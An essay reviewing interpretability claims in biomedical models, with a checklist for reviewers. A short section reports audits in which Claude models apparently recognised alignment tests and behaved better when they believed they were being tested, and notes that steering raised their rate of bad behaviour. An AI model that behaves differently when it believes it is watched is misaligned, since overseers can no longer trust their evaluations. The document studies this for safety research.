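In *GCOA-Net*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained a network to sort breast tumours into five subtypes, using data from 1,059 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. The inputs were gene activity, DNA methylation (chemical tags that help to control genes) and microRNAs (short molecules that dampen genes' activity). For each subtype, the gene with the highest gradient-based attribution score was one a cancer specialist would recognise, such as ERBB2, also called HER2, for the HER2-enriched subtype. They infer from this agreement with known biology that "the model does not rely on spurious correlates".

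This doesn't follow. The subtype labels came from PAM50, a standard test that assigns subtypes from the activity of 50 genes, and the top gene for every subtype is one of those 50. Any model that predicted the labels accurately from gene activity would probably give such genes high scores, just as random heart-disease rules would usually have matched a clinical family. A list of top features also can't show that a model ignores everything else. The network had 41,974 inputs, and some could reflect which hospital supplied the tumour or how a laboratory processed it.

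When Li, Zhang and Zhang removed all the gene-activity readings from the trained network's input, its accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 86.8%. At least 85% of the answers that had been right must have stayed right, even if every wrong answer became right. The network may still use ERBB2 when its reading is available, but for most patients it could reach the right answer without any gene-activity readings.

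They had better evidence against some spurious correlates. When they left one tissue-collection site at a time out of training and tested the network there, accuracy averaged 90.3% and never fell below 87.2%. A network that depended heavily on the quirks of particular sites would probably have done worse. They also call their explanations a "hypothesis generator" and acknowledge that all their evidence comes from one archive. They would have been justified in writing, "The highest-scoring genes include some that define the subtypes, and accuracy held up at sites left out of training."

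Mahmoud, Mounir and Gad (2026) were more careful in *Graph informed biomarker discovery framework using transcriptomic machine learning for glioblastoma prognosis*. They predicted whether patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, would live longer than 357 days. They developed the model on 147 patients and froze its features, settings and threshold before testing it on 131 patients from a Chinese archive. They calculated SHAP scores only after this test, and they describe the scores as "model-level attribution, not causal biology".

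They also looked for *pathways*, groups of genes that work together, and found that genes involved in inflammation and the response to low oxygen were more active in patients who died sooner. They describe this result as context for the two groups of patients, not as validation of the classifier. That is right, because their main pathway analysis compared the patients' gene activity and didn't use the classifier. A reader who saw "low oxygen" in a paper about a predictive model could easily assume the model detects it.

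Mahmoud and colleagues worded their findings carefully, but not every inference they drew was sound. Of their model's 100 features, 65 combined a gene's activity with that of related genes. They note that 9 of the 15 features with the highest SHAP scores were of this kind and take this as support for including them, but 15 features chosen at random would have included about 10.

It may also be easier to make modest claims about a weak model. The AUROC on the Chinese patients was 0.609, slightly below the 0.615 from age alone. The breast-cancer network performed far better, though on a quite different task. The overstated claim about it is therefore more likely to mislead people, because readers tend to trust explanations of a model that works.

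### When several kinds of evidence agree

Li, Zhang and Zhang present the HER2 result as convergent evidence because the gene, the methylation near it and a microRNA all received high scores. In *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*, Lewandowski (2026) criticises this kind of reasoning in research on the microbes that live in the human body. Multi-omics research combines several kinds of molecular measurement, and the fallacy is to treat agreement among them as evidence of a mechanism.

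Autistic people's gut microbes, for example, differ on average from other people's. But many autistic people eat a restricted diet, and diet changes gut microbes. It can also change the chemicals those microbes produce and markers of immune activity. All three measurements could therefore make a convincing case that microbes affect brain development, even if autism led to the restricted diet and the diet caused the other differences.

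Lewandowski contrasts this with classical biochemistry. If an enzyme binds another molecule in a test tube, the enzyme may act on that molecule. Confirming the binding with a second technique would add little, but finding less of the expected product after removing the enzyme would be evidence that the enzyme helps produce it. An extra measurement is useful if it rules something out, for example by showing which change came first.

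The same applies to claims about models. A rule, a probe and an attribution score might all point to inflammation in the surgical network because all three reflect how ill the patients are. One intervention with a matched control would be stronger evidence than a fourth association. In the breast-cancer study, agreement between the layers was partly built in, because the network's graph contained only links that biologists had already proposed between genes, methylation and microRNAs. Accuracy fell to 88.0% when the researchers shuffled these links, below the 89.1% they got without passing information along links at all. This shows that the real links helped prediction, but not that the highlighted ones control the subtype.

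Lewandowski also describes *assumption laundering*, in which researchers adopt an uncertain premise for convenience and later report it as a finding. The surgical researchers might begin by treating protein and temperature as signs of inflammation, then refer to "the inflammation rule" in their results, and finally write that the network detects inflammation. Lewandowski's remedy is to label each important feature as measured, inferred, predicted, attributed or perturbed, which here would mean labelling the protein level as measured and the inflammation as inferred.

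A model can be accurate even when the finding drawn from it is wrong. One study reported microbial signatures of 33 types of cancer in blood and tissue, and its models could apparently tell the cancers apart. Other researchers concluded that data-processing errors and falsely identified microbes had made this possible, and *Nature* later retracted the paper.

### What contextualisation is good for

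Relating rules to concepts is still a good way to decide what to test. Lewandowski describes how an analysis of gut microbes, together with a mathematical model, identified *Clostridium scindens* as a possible defence against *C. difficile*, a dangerous gut infection. Researchers used this result to choose which species to study, then connected the bacterium to the processing of bile acids and showed in experiments that it protected against infection.

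Explanations of language models can provide leads in the same way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to turn activations into readable text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the text suggested that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers then used other methods to look for corroborating evidence.

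Contextualisation also helps to find errors, and it is often more useful for this when a rule surprises an expert than when the expert recognises it. A doctor surprised by the asthma rule in the pneumonia project would look for the reason, whereas experts tend to stop investigating once they recognise a rule.

Finally, a name gives experts something to discuss. A surgeon can do little with "feature 3177", but a surgeon who is told that the feature seems to mean "inflammation" might suggest a rival label and a group of patients for whom the two labels predict different activations. Testing the feature on those patients could show that the original name is wrong.

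### Do explanations have to be faithful?

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that explanations constructed after training can produce scientific knowledge even if they describe the model imperfectly. Oh cites studies of human experts which found that what they attend to often differs from the reasoning they report, so their explanations are partly reconstructions. We trust experts anyway because their judgements have proved reliable. Oh concludes that it would be inconsistent to demand a complete account of the reasoning from a machine.

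Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model. Oh replies that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to understand as the model itself. All scientific models simplify, and a simplification can still be informative if scientists know where it fails. Oh calls this *bounded factivity*. Another worry is that people will see what they expect to see in an explanation. Oh answers that human experts have the same weakness, and that science manages it by testing their ideas.

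This is a good defence of using explanations to study the world. If a model's rules suggest that inflammation leads to complications, doctors can investigate that in patients, and it won't matter much whether the rules described the model accurately. But the comparison with experts doesn't support claims about what drives a model, because a doctor's good record is a reason to trust the diagnosis but not the doctor's account of how they reached it. Oh also points out that researchers can check an explanation by examining the inside of an AI system, which they can't do with a doctor's mind. An unchecked explanation of a model is therefore harder to excuse.

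Oh also limits the defence to models that scientists train to predict natural phenomena, not generative models, and excludes explanation methods that perform no better than random ones. The defence depends on empirical testing, which authors skip when they treat a plausible explanation as a finding.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Many safety researchers care more about whether an explanation helps than whether it is true. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

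The DeepMind team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with this recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This showed that the tests had been misleading, and the researchers did not need a full account of the network to discover it.

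Proxy tasks can also expose mistaken beliefs. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how well they reconstructed activations. They expected probes built on the resulting features to work better on unfamiliar data. When they tested this, they found it was mostly false, which they had not learned from the better reconstruction scores.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Suppose removing an "inflammation" direction from the surgical network eliminates many false alarms at one hospital. The direction might instead track intensive care, which is correlated with inflammation at that hospital. The correction could then fail at a hospital that treats inflamed patients on ordinary wards, and the first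 hospital's results would not have revealed this risk.

Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much theory researchers need to anticipate such failures. Usefulness is a good enough reason to use a tool, provided somebody keeps checking it in new conditions, but it doesn't justify saying that the model "represents honesty". A pragmatic researcher could just as well write "this probe detected lies in our test conversations".

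### What people do when they can intervene

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigate errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first saw attribution scores, descriptions and example images for internal components. Later they could also weaken or strengthen a component and see how the prediction changed.

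When they had only attribution scores, all eight participants reasoned from correlation, for example by guessing that text had caused an error because a text-related component scored highly. Once they could intervene, all eight tested a cause, and six stated a hypothesis first. Six also said afterwards that they based their trust on how the model had responded. Before they could intervene, the two participants who expressed strong trust had based it on how plausible the explanations seemed.

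This is encouraging, but it is better evidence about tools than about people's habits. In the first phase, participants could not use the software to test a cause. The phases always came in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change, and the errors were easy to spot. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits.

Intervening also did not guarantee understanding. One participant corrected the first error after four attempts without identifying either the problem or the component responsible. Another called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis", although Labarta and colleagues do not report anyone suppressing a random component for comparison. By the standards of the table above, this was an intervention effect without a matched control. Five participants did mention limits of their causal claims without being asked, and one wondered whether changing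 a concept might affect others.

### Reviewing a claim in order

Joshi and colleagues give authors a checklist covering the quantity measured, the level of the evidence and the claim, the alternatives not ruled out, and the scope. A reviewer can check similar points by starting with the claim and rewording any part the evidence doesn't support.

Suppose a paper's abstract reads: "Our network predicts which patients will return to hospital by assessing frailty, which drives its predictions." The researchers tested the network on 500 patients, and it predicted that 75 of them would return.

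1. Find the strongest verb and decide what evidence it needs. "Drives" requires an intervention on the network's input or activations, so a match between rules and frailty cannot support it.
2. Check that the rules describe the network. The extracted rules agree with it on 455 patients (91%), but always answering "no return" would agree on 425 (85%). The rules also miss 30 of the 75 patients the network flags, so they are only a partial description.
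3. Check the concept labels and the control. Doctors who had not seen the rules assessed frailty. Of the 60 patients the rules select, 42 (70%) are frail, compared with 132 of the other 440 (30%), a gap of 40 percentage points. Random rules that select 60 patients of similar ages typically have a gap of 25 points, and 3 out of 999 reach 40. That gives a p-value of 4/1,000, or 0.004.
4. Count everything the researchers tried. They tested eight concepts, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Frailty still passes, but the other seven concepts did not, and the abstract should mention them.
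5. Compare the intervention with its control. Setting walking speed and grip strength to healthy values reverses 24 of the 75 positive predictions. Matched changes to two unrelated readings reverse 20. Chance could easily explain a difference of four.
6. Establish how far the result extends. All the patients came from one hospital, and the researchers used one network and one extraction method. Another defensible method might have produced a different claim, as happened with the circuits in Mahale's study of documentation for the EU AI Act.
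7. Rewrite the claim. The evidence supports this: "At one hospital, rules that partly describe our network selected frail patients more often than matched random rules did. Changing two signs of frailty did not clearly affect its predictions more than changing unrelated readings."

To keep the word "drives", the researchers would need to repeat the intervention on many more patients and show that the frailty edit has a clearly larger effect than its control.
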